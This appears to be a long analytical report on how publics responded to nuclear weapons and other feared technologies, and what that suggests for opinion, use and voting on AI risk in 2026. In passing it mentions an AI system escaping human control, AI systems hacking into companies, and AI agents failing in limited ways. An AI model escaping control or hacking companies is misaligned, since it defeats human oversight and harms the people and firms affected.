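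Surveys can't completely rule out numbing, since a numb person and an indifferent one would both report little worry. In 1983, after watching a film about nuclear war, people were much less likely to say they put the threat out of their minds, which suggests some had been doing so. Fear may also have affected private decisions. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, a study of telephone surveys from 1990, found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, although people with insecure lives might both save less and fear more.

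Trust in deterrence is harder to assess, because few of the surveys Fiske reviewed measured it directly. Most Americans wanted both superpowers to stop building weapons but did not want the United States to stop alone, which is the best sign of such trust. Inattention and a sense of powerlessness together explain most of the public's calm, and belief in deterrence probably explains much of the rest. Numbing describes the average citizen poorly, though it may describe some people well.

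### The return of fear and the freeze campaign

Nuclear fear came back around 1980 as relations between the superpowers worsened. President Reagan increased military spending, and the United States planned to station new missiles in West Germany. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official, said that everyone could survive a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that three-quarters of Americans in one late-1981 poll expected nuclear war within a few years. Gallup's figure at the end of 1983 was lower, with 52 percent putting the chance of a world war within ten years at one half or more. By 1989, that share had fallen to 29 percent.

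In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, drafted a proposal that people could understand without following strategists' arguments about missile types. The United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and each would check that the other had stopped. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, and about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour one. If the two figures describe the same public, at least six in ten held both views. Similarly, some Americans want to pause AI but doubt that China would.

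On 12 June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York for disarmament, a million by some estimates. That year voters in nine of the ten states with a nuclear freeze measure on the ballot approved it. In California, though, only about 52 percent voted yes, far below the support in national polls. Agreeing with a pollster has no consequences, and by election day voters had heard the administration argue against the freeze for months. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution, but the Senate did not. The next year Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan.

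### What "The Day After" changed

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area and the misery of the survivors. Estimates of its audience range from just over 80 million to about 100 million. Freeze groups organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over, and supporters of deterrence attacked it for the same reason.

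Researchers had weeks of notice before *The Day After* aired, so they could measure opinion beforehand. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed a set of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it aired. Running both surveys on the same evening left little time for other news to affect the answers, but it could measure only first reactions. Fiske reviewed these teams' early results along with many others.

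| What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Time spent thinking about nuclear war | Rose, then faded after several weeks |
| Expectations about food, medical care and rebuilding | Became bleaker |
| Chances of surviving, and wish to survive | Fell |
| Estimated likelihood of nuclear war | Changed in Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, but not in Fiske's review |
| Belief that one's own actions could help | Fell in Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, but did not change in Fiske's review |
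| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |
| Intention to act | Rose, though people mostly sought information |

Many of these changes also occurred among people who had not watched the film. If, for example, worry rises by ten points among viewers and eight among non-viewers, watching the film can explain only about two points of the viewers' increase, and the surrounding publicity may explain the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because people chose whether to watch and then talked to each other about it.

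The film did not shift opinion on policy, partly because about 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze. It also showed what a nuclear war would be like, which hardly anyone disputed, but not how to prevent one. Viewers came away with a clearer picture of the disaster but felt no more able to stop it, and perhaps less able. The White House and Congress received no flood of protest. The one surprise in the national surveys was a rise in support for Reagan, whom many people had expected the film to damage. Crossen and colleagues interpreted this as the public rallying around its leader.

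### Did the campaign change policy?

Historians disagree about how much the public influenced what came next. Early in the decade, Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* credits the movement with preventing nuclear war. Others, such as Paul Lettow, argue that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and acted on his own convictions.

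Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, puts more weight on the events of autumn 1983, including the film. Reagan saw it a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". But that same autumn Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and nearly mistook a NATO exercise for an attack, and an election was approaching. Any of these could have softened his language. He did not change course immediately, and the new missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

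The campaign did not achieve a freeze. It probably made arms control more attractive to politicians, since White House officials took it seriously enough to organise against it, but the 1987 treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to sign. The sociologist David Meyer describes such achievements as "modest wins" that took extraordinary effort. That seems about right, though nobody can say what Reagan would have done without the marches.

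### Broad concern and brief mobilization

Americans' response to nuclear weapons resembles their response to AI in several ways. Large majorities expressed concern and supported limits, but few worried day to day, and even fewer took political action over the issue. Periods of protest followed tangible developments, such as fallout in milk or new missiles in Europe.

People seem to have stayed engaged longer when reminders of the danger continued. Atmospheric tests contaminated food for years, and the campaign against them lasted as long. The missile crisis and *The Day After* were single events, and attention faded within months or weeks. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that one AI incident, even a frightening one, would not hold the public's attention for long.

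The test ban dealt with the part of the danger that people could see, and the disarmament movement lost most of its support while the arsenals kept growing. People who want stricter control of AI could lose public support in the same way. A law that stopped AI systems from hacking into companies, for example, might calm the public without making superintelligence any safer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

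Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI. Opponents of nuclear weapons could not boycott them, so they had to persuade a few governments. People who object to AI can also boycott a product or sue its maker, but they face companies that earn money by continuing to build it.

Ordinary people had no use for nuclear weapons in their daily lives, and those who accepted them did so for security or, in some towns, for jobs. So people can put up with a technology that could kill them all even if they don't use it themselves. Acceptance of AI may be even harder to reverse, because a ban would take away something that many people use every day.

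After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, people could not dispute that nuclear weapons worked, though they still argued about whether there would be a nuclear war. The claim that such a war might end the human species also remained disputed, and it gained new scientific support only in the early 1980s, when researchers including Carl Sagan warned of a "nuclear winter". People disagree about both how AI could cause extinction and how likely that is. If eighty years of agreement on the destructive power of nuclear weapons produced only short periods of protest, it will probably be even harder to hold the public's attention with warnings about a danger that has not been demonstrated.

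Someone has to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. False alarms and faulty computers have brought that decision closer than anyone intended, but deterrence gives whoever makes it a strong reason to hold back. Deterrence would not restrain an AI system that had escaped human control and did not fear retaliation. Threats could still discourage governments and companies from building such a system if their leaders believed it would endanger them too.

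## Five feared technologies and what became of them

In vitro fertilization, recombinant DNA, nuclear power, genetically modified food and automation were all feared, but fear alone seldom stopped them. Most refusals came where someone had to give permission first. For example, Austrian voters kept a finished nuclear plant from opening, and European supermarkets took genetically modified food off their shelves. All five had civilian users or customers, which makes them more like AI than nuclear weapons are, although few people expected any of them to end humanity.

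### In vitro fertilization

In vitro fertilization (IVF) joins egg and sperm outside the body and places the embryo in the womb. Critics feared that handling embryos would produce abnormal babies, and many people thought the procedure unnatural. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". A 1975 federal order barred the American health department from funding IVF experiments without approval from a national ethics board. The department did not form that board until January 1978, according to Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby*.

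Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born healthy in England on 25 July 1978. In a Gallup poll of 2,684 Americans less than two weeks later, 60 percent favoured IVF and 28 percent opposed it (Kiefer, 2003, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*). Fifty-three percent said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child.

The two polls can't show how much opinion moved, though people often describe a quick turn from revulsion to approval. Someone can think a procedure is against God's will and still not want to deny it to others, and Gallup reminded respondents in its question that IVF would help childless couples. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that people first reacted with wonder and hope, and that some people are rewriting the history now that the public opposes cloning and "designer babies". The Conversation's *Scared of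 CRISPR?* also argues that hostile coverage of IVF misrepresented public opinion.

One healthy baby was weak evidence that IVF was safe. Even if 19 in 20 IVF births went wrong, the first baby would have had a 5 percent chance of being healthy. A long run of n healthy births lets statisticians rule out only risks above about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so it takes about 300 healthy births to rule out a risk above 1 percent. The birth probably reassured people because they could see the baby and her parents in the newspaper.

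The U.S. government's ethics board found IVF research acceptable in 1979, according to Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979). The government still did not fund it, and private clinics went ahead without federal money. In Australia, public support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*.

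By May 2024, 82 percent of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10 percent called it wrong, the Illinois Baptist reported. Only 49 percent approved of destroying unused frozen embryos, though, and Gallup found that 43 percent favoured giving embryos some legal protection. The fear of abnormal babies faded as healthy children grew up, but the moral dispute about embryos continues because it doesn't depend on whether the children are healthy.

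### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that such a microbe could escape and spread cancer. Others feared that escaped microbes would spread antibiotic resistance.

Scientists in the field were the first to call for a halt. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and laboratories largely complied. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments judged riskier, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement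 into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

That summer Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held televised hearings, and the city council asked for a pause in the work. The city then appointed a review board of residents from outside the field, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council wrote the added safeguards into law in February.

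From 1978 the National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines in stages. Laboratories then did far more experiments with less containment, and no epidemic followed, so it is hard to argue that the original rules had prevented a disaster. American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

There are few national polls from the years of the dispute. In a 1986 survey for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, 66 percent of Americans thought genetic engineering would make life better for everyone, but 52 percent thought its products were at least somewhat likely to seriously endanger people or the environment. At least 18 percent must have held both views, so the research could go ahead without the public considering it safe.

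### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power feared accidents, radiation and waste that would stay dangerous for thousands of years. In October 1978, American supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent harm to anyone's health.

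Before the accident, Americans who favoured building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points in the Harris poll. Shortly afterwards the lead was one point. It recovered to 19 points in August, disappeared twice in the autumn around the publication of an official inquiry, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. The net change was equivalent to 7 in every 100 people switching from support to opposition.

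Later accounts disagree about what this proves. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* treats the sudden drop as evidence that a frightening incident can greatly change public opinion. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* argues that support for more plants took three years to drop, and that by then Americans had stopped worrying about energy supplies. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes ambivalence after 1979 and firm majority opposition only after the far worse Chernobyl accident in 1986. The Harris figures support a middle position, that the accident moved opinion sharply but about half of the effect wore off within nine months.

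American utilities also stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so it can't have been the cause. They placed their last order for decades in 1978, as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected. Most Americans already opposed having a plant in their own community. In October 1978, 56 percent were opposed and 35 percent were in favour, and the balance hardly changed after the accident.

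People in other countries reacted differently to the same news, and those countries also made different decisions. According to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and barely changed in Japan and West Germany. It may have fallen in France, although 76 percent of the French considered the accident serious or catastrophic.

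| Country | Decision | Recent opinion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Utilities ordered no reactors for about 30 years after 1978 | 61% favour nuclear energy, 35% oppose it (March 2025) |
| Austria | Voters rejected a finished plant in 1978 | 76% approve of having no plants (March 2026) |
| France | Government began a large building programme in 1974 | 48% favour new plants, 25% oppose them (November 2024) |
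| Germany | Government chose to exit in 2000, delayed in 2010, and reversed the delay in 2011 | 53% call the exit wrong, 40% right (March 2026) |

Austria rejected nuclear power by a very narrow margin. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* cites research that over half of the people living near the Zwentendorf plant supported it in the early 1970s, while more than 30 percent were indifferent. A protest movement then grew, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum after failing to win the opposition's votes in parliament. When he hinted he might resign if he lost, members of the opposition People's Party campaigned harder for a "no", according to hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*.

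On 5 November 1978, 50.5 percent of Austrian voters opposed opening the plant. The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021) puts the margin at 29,469 votes, so fewer than 15,000 people could have reversed the result by switching sides. Some opponents may have cared more about removing Kreisky than about stopping the reactor. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and the unused plant eventually cost about €1 billion, according to Zwentendorf's *After the Referendum*.

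Austrians now treat opposition to nuclear power as part of their national identity, but politicians kept arguing about opening Zwentendorf until Chernobyl. Bayer concludes that the parties did more than the protesters or the public to create the later consensus. The vote prevented the plant from opening, and most people came to agree with the outcome. This resembles the rationalization that psychologists have found after other policy changes, though Chernobyl gave Austrians a separate reason to be glad of their decision.

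The French government launched its nuclear programme after the oil shock of 1973, without a referendum or a vote in parliament. Ifop's *Entre nucléaire et renouvelables, les Français n'arrivent pas à choisir* (2025) reports that half of the French called nuclear power the most promising energy source in 1974, and 32 percent did in 2025. But according to L'Echo du Mardi, the share who wanted the country to keep building plants averaged only 24 percent from 1977 on, before reaching 50 percent in 2022. France has run one of the world's largest reactor fleets for decades while most people did not want it to grow.

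The French still fear nuclear accidents. A survey by the country's nuclear safety authority (ASNR, 2025) found that 64 percent of respondents believed nuclear plants took every precaution, the highest share since 2007, but only 7 percent ruled out an accident in France on the scale of the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Respondents also rated how deadly 23 hazards could be, and AI ranked near the bottom, with 18 percent calling its risk of death high.

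Germany's Green Party grew out of the protest movement. It entered the national government with the Social Democrats and won a gradual phase-out of nuclear power in 2000 (DW, *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says*, 2026). A conservative coalition extended the plants' lives in 2010. Chancellor Angela Merkel reinstated the phase-out after Fukushima, and the last plant closed in 2023. By April 2025, 55 percent of Germans favoured going back to nuclear power (Shelton, *German poll*, 2025). Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in March 2026 that he regretted the phase-out but could not undo it.

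Germans' regret about the nuclear exit is weaker than the polls first suggest. In SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026), 53 percent thought the exit had been wrong, but only 39 percent wanted nuclear power among the country's future sources of electricity. Some of the 53 percent probably objected to closing working plants but do not want to pay for new ones.

Support has recovered in several countries, mainly when people worried about energy. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* notes that a majority of Americans opposed nuclear energy only in 2016, when gas was cheap, and suggests that inflation may have helped support rise after 2022. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion?* links the European recovery to the war in Ukraine, which led people to think about nuclear power more in terms of economics than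 risk. People are still less willing to accept a nuclear plant near where they live. In March 2026, 53 percent of Americans opposed one in their own area, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered, usually so that the plants survive weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. Critics feared allergies, unknown effects on health, the spread of genes to wild plants, and farmers' dependence on a few seed companies.

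American regulators decided in 1992 to treat most GM foods like other foods, without special labels. Farmers began planting GM soybeans and maize widely in 1996, and these crops now cover more than 90 percent of the country's soybean and maize fields. Shoppers had little chance to object. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 57 percent of Americans called GM foods unsafe to eat, though many of them must have been eating such foods regularly. Californians voted on mandatory labels in 2012 and rejected them by 51 to 49 percent after food and seed companies spent heavily to defeat the measure. National labelling became compulsory only in 2022.

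GM soybeans arrived in Europe in 1996, months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Officials had long assured the public that beef was safe, so people trusted their assurances about GM food less. Environmental groups and newspapers campaigned against the crops, and by 1999 British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. European governments approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 each government has been able to ban GM cultivation in its own territory, and more than half have done so.

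In the European Union's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 23 percent of respondents were in favour of encouraging GM food and 61 percent were against, while 70 percent called GM food fundamentally unnatural. The share who said GM ingredients in food worried them fell from 66 percent in 2010 to 27 percent in 2019, but much of that drop may come from a change in the survey's format. The earlier survey asked about each hazard separately, while the later one had people choose up to five from a list.

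Europeans have bought some products made using GM crops, despite their reputation for refusing GM food. From 1996, British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled GM tomato paste that cost less by weight than ordinary paste, and it sold well until the controversy grew. European farmers also feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soy. The meat and milk carry no GM label, so shoppers buy them much as Americans buy GM maize. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence and found that the GM crops on the market posed no higher risk to health than conventional ones.

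### Automation

Starting in 1811, machine breaking spread from Nottinghamshire to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The Luddites, who took their name from a mythical leader, were mostly textile workers. They feared lower wages and the loss of skilled trades, and often attacked employers who had cut pay while sparing others who used similar machines. Nobody polled them, and most could not vote. Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death in 1812, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813.

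The machines spread and Britain grew richer, but the workers who feared for their trades were often right. The number of handloom weavers fell from roughly 240,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 50,000 by the middle of the century, and their pay collapsed long before that. Later generations earned higher wages, but these came too late to help older weavers.

Americans had a similar scare in the early 1960s, when computers and automatic machinery were entering factories and offices. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, warning that machines would soon produce almost without limit with few workers. It proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. A national commission reported in 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs but not the need for work. By then unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent, from 6.7 percent in 1961.

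People still worry about losing jobs to each new kind of machine, whatever happened with the last one. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 72 percent of Americans said they were worried about a future in which robots and computers do many human jobs.

Fear of displacement rarely stops adoption because employers usually make the decision, not the workers who might lose their jobs. An employer who doesn't buy the machine risks losing customers to a cheaper rival. Customers gain a little from lower prices, so few object. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey has argued that rulers before the industrial revolution sometimes blocked machines because they feared unrest more than they wanted the profits. By 1812 the British government had more to gain from allowing factories to use machines than from blocking them.

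Workers have won better terms where they could stop work altogether. In 1960 dockworkers on the American West Coast, whose union could close the ports, accepted new cargo machinery in return for protection against layoffs and a $29 million fund. They influenced who paid for the change but did not prevent it.

### Testing the explanations

Nuclear power and GM food are the best tests of these explanations because several countries made different decisions about the same technology. In the table, "yes" means that an explanation helps account for the outcome, whether the factor it names was present or absent. "Partly" means that it works for some countries or periods, and "no" means that it adds little or suggests the opposite outcome.

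| Explanation | IVF | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | GM food | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit visible to the user | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| A vivid accident | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Available substitutes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Trust in regulators | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Organized opposition | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
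| Someone could say no | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Visible benefits explain the acceptance of IVF well, since couples who wanted a baby could see what they would gain. The lack of such benefits also helps explain why Europeans saw little point in GM crops that mainly helped farmers. But Americans ate those crops even though they gained no more from them than Europeans did, and Cambridge approved recombinant DNA research before it had produced any medicines.

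Accidents matter less than their fame suggests. Austria voted against nuclear power before Three Mile Island, and France kept building plants after it. Fukushima did change German policy, but Germany already had a strong antinuclear party and an exit plan from 2000. Support for GM food was damaged by a failure of beef regulation unrelated to genetic modification, probably because it reduced trust in regulators, as theories of acceptable risk would predict. Trust alone can't explain American nuclear opinion, though, because perceptions of safety barely changed after Three Mile Island even as support for new plants dropped.

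Societies can refuse a technology more easily when they have a substitute. Austria could still expand its hydropower, and European shoppers could buy ordinary soybeans, whereas France had little oil or gas of its own and many infertile couples had no other way to have a biological child. Yet Germany and France could both have burned imported coal, so substitutes don't fully explain why they chose differently. Both countries also had organized opposition, so that doesn't fully explain the difference either. French protesters lost most of their battles, and the Luddites, who were also organized, lost completely.

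The explanation that fits the most cases is whether people had a real chance to refuse the technology. Austrian voters, German coalition partners and European supermarkets did, while French voters in 1974, English weavers and American shoppers had little or none. US officials could deny IVF federal money but couldn't stop private clinics, so the research continued. People with a chance to refuse don't always take it, and Cambridge gave its approval. The chance lets fear affect the outcome, but the decision also depends on benefits, substitutes and trust.

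This explanation is also the most likely to be circular, because after any refusal a historian can find the person who refused. Avoiding that requires knowing, before the decision is made, whose consent the law or the market requires. AI currently looks more like automation and American GM food, since employers and software companies add it to things people already use. Local permits for data centers are one exception.

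### What was left out

Five cases are too few to test six explanations. Even if each explanation is simply present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, so several theories will fit the record equally well. Countries within a case can't be counted as independent evidence, because Germans and Austrians, for example, watched the same disasters on television.

These cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. People remember IVF because a loud controversy ended happily. They have forgotten fears that never caught on, and they think of the warnings that proved right as matters of pollution or public health. In 1925, for example, public health experts warned that adding lead to petrol would poison the public. American companies sold leaded petrol to drivers for another seventy years, and it damaged many children's brains. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans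 and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them, after scientists had found severe ozone loss over Antarctica.

Some of the fears in these five cases proved wrong and others right. IVF did not produce a generation of abnormal children, and no engineered epidemic escaped from Cambridge, but weavers lost their trade and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. A list of cases made from memory can't show how often alarm is justified. To estimate that, researchers would need to collect warnings from old newspapers without knowing how they turned out, and then check them.

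### Past alarms and the view of survivors

People who doubt that AI will cause extinction often point out that earlier generations also predicted disaster from new technology and were usually wrong. This argument has some force, because frightened people tend to imagine the worst version of a technology, while engineers and regulators fix faults as they appear, in ways that are hard to foresee. If most alarms have been false, a new one deserves some suspicion before anyone examines its details.

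The usual reply is that anyone looking back at this record will find that humanity has survived all its inventions so far, whether they were safe or humanity was lucky. If a past technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. A 2010 article by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a related effect, an "anthropic shadow" over the evidence of past catastrophes.

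How much this weakens the argument depends on whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose the feared technologies all had the same chance of ending humanity, either 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and someone starts out thinking the two equally likely. The chance of surviving five of them is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, at the higher risk, and 0.999^5, or 99.5 percent, at the lower one. If survival counts like any other observation, it raises the probability of the lower risk from 50 percent to 99.5/(99.5 + 59), or about 63 percent. Surviving fifty technologies would raise it above 99 percent.

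Some philosophers reject this calculation. They argue that observers can only find that they survived, so this finding can't favour either risk and the probability should stay at 50 percent. Others reply that a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he couldn't have wondered about it if he had died. The dispute is unresolved, but even if survival is evidence of a lower risk, five cases provide little reassurance.

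Smaller disasters are better evidence than humanity's survival, because they leave people alive to observe them. If inventions had often come close to ending humanity, we would expect some to have killed a tenth or a half of the world's population. No accident with a civilian technology has come anywhere near that. This is a good reason to think that most past technologies carried little risk of extinction, whatever one infers from humanity's survival.

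The history of these technologies is reassuring about AI only if AI would also fail on a smaller scale first. Societies survived accidents with reactors and medicines and learned from them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to leave no second chance. If they are right, people can learn little about it from past accidents that were survivable. Sceptics think AI systems will fail in visible and limited ways, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, long before they could threaten everyone. On that view, people would have time to correct the danger, although they don't always use such time, as the long sale of leaded petrol shows.

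## What people do: use, votes and protest

Americans who worry about AI have mostly kept using it. Many voted against the data centers that run it when they had the chance in November 2026. Protests about extinction have stayed small. Acting usually takes more effort than answering a pollster, so actions can be better evidence of what people care about, but the same action can have several motives.

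### Whether use reassures people

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people alive. That figure counts a programmer who works with AI all day the same as someone who asked for one recipe.

Evidence is mixed on whether using AI makes people less worried about it. In Fox News' polls of American voters, use and worry rose together. Comparing age groups provides another rough test, since Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 58 percent of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10 percent of those 65 and over. Yet by April 2026 the two groups were about equally concerned that AI would end the human race, because concern had fallen among the young and risen among the old. Growing use could have reassured the young, but it doesn't explain the rise among older people, many of whom also started using AI in those years.

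People can also be keen to use something they fear. In a 2025 article, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people who understood AI less were more willing to use it, largely because it seemed magical to them. Differences in fear of AI's impact on humanity did not explain the pattern.

Even if AI users were clearly less worried about extinction than non-users, that would not show that using AI reduces worry, since worried people may avoid AI in the first place. To test this, researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users free access and some training, then ask everyone in the group about extinction a few months later.

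### Does using AI mean consenting to the risk?

Starr inferred from people's behaviour which risks they accept. This inference works best when people can avoid a danger by refusing the activity, as they can with skiing, but someone who gives up AI is still exposed to any extinction risk it poses.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 15 percent, the median American's estimate in 2023, and rises in proportion to the number of AI users. If one of 1.2 billion users quits, the risk falls by 0.15/1.2 billion, or about one in eight billion. That user loses all of AI's help for a gain in safety far too small to notice. People who want cleaner air still drive to work for the same reason. The calculation probably overstates the effect of quitting, because AI companies raise money on expected future sales and would not slow down over one lost customer.

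The reduction of one in eight billion would apply to about eight billion people, so on these assumptions each person who quit would save one life on average. Someone who cared about strangers as much as about themselves would have a strong reason to stop. If quitting has only a thousandth of that effect, the reason is much weaker. Heavy use therefore suggests that most people either think their own use makes no difference or give little weight to tiny changes in a risk to everyone, neither of which amounts to consent.

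Consent normally also requires knowing about a danger and being able to refuse it. Employees whose company requires them to use AI can't easily refuse, and people resigned to AI don't believe refusing would help. Users also can't consent on behalf of the billions of people who have never used a chatbot.

The opposite view is that people who act as if a danger were negligible probably believe it is. Telling a pollster that AI could end humanity has no consequences for the respondent. Collective action problems also don't explain why people behave normally in private matters, where they would gain by acting on the belief even if no one else did. Someone who expected the world to end soon would have little reason to save for retirement. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to financial markets. If investors expected AI either to kill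 everyone or to make everyone rich within a few decades, they would want to save less, and inflation-adjusted interest rates would be high. The economists argued that rates were too low to fit either expectation.

This argument is strong against a belief in high and imminent risk, but weak against a belief in moderate or distant risk. A 15 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.2 percent a year, close to the chance that a 40-year-old American dies of any cause in a given year. Most 40-year-olds know they could die and still pay into a pension. A 50 percent chance within ten years is about 6.7 percent a year, and someone who believed the risk was that high would have good reason to change their plans. Since few people seem to have changed theirs, some poll respondents who call extinction "likely" probably don't mean it literally, or don't expect it soon.

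### How voters rated AI in November 2026

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In a voter poll by the research firm SSRS for CNN, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote, and another 33 percent a major factor. Fifty-seven percent said AI would mostly hurt society. Voters gave higher priority to the cost of living and corruption, according to HeadTopics' *How Democrats used anger over data centers to flip red states* (2026), a repost of CNN's report.

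NBC and CBS published almost the same numbers as CNN, but these don't confirm CNN's result because six large news organisations used the same SSRS poll, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described data centers as "a top issue" for a majority of voters. That group is a majority only if it includes the 33 percent who chose "major factor", and a voter can have many major factors. In the same poll, voters also picked the nation's top issue from a list of six, but AI was not on the list, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*.

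These results look very different from The Argument's finding in June that only 6 percent put AI in their top two issues. Most of the difference probably comes from the format.

| Poll (2026) | What voters had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, June | Name their top two issues | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, published in October | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% "very important" |
| CNN/SSRS, November | Rate several factors in their vote | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" (with data centers) |

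When people rate issues one at a time, they can call all of them important. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), the share of registered voters who called an issue very important ranged from 84 percent for the economy to 23 percent for policies on gay, lesbian and transgender people. AI ranked eleventh of the 16 issues. The shares add up to 823 percent, so the average voter called about eight issues very important, compared with the two that a top-two question allows.

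If voters had picked their top two at random from the issues they called very important, roughly 44 × 2/8.2 ≈ 11 percent would have picked AI. In The Argument's poll only 6 percent did, so many people seem to be concerned about AI but few make it a top priority. That poll came months earlier, though, and concern may have grown since.

AI looks even more important to voters when a poll question mentions only a candidate's position on AI and leaves out other reasons to choose a candidate, such as party or position on the cost of living. In September, nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

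### What the election results can't show

We can't tell from these figures how many people voted with extinction in mind. The exact wording of the exit poll question is also unclear, because published accounts differ. CNN's report refers to "AI and data centers", CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) to "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* to data centers alone. Under any of these wordings, a voter concerned only about electricity bills could have answered "crucial". The 57 percent who expect AI to mostly hurt society may also be thinking of jobs or misinformation.

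AI's effect on the results is also uncertain. Garofalo (2026) writes in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party already pointed to a Democratic victory, though a smaller one. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, but they voted mostly for Republican candidates.

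In Texas, a group supporting the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico sent mail to people living within five miles of a proposed or approved data center and blamed his opponent for the project. Talarico won normally Republican Kaufman County, one of the targeted counties, by one point. But he won the state by 12 points, so the county's result could mostly reflect the statewide swing. A fair test would compare the swing in the targeted areas with the swing in similar areas that received no mail.

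Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports better evidence, from a survey of 1,000 adults in August. People who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But voters who had already settled on a Democrat may instead have adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

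### The AI industry's election money

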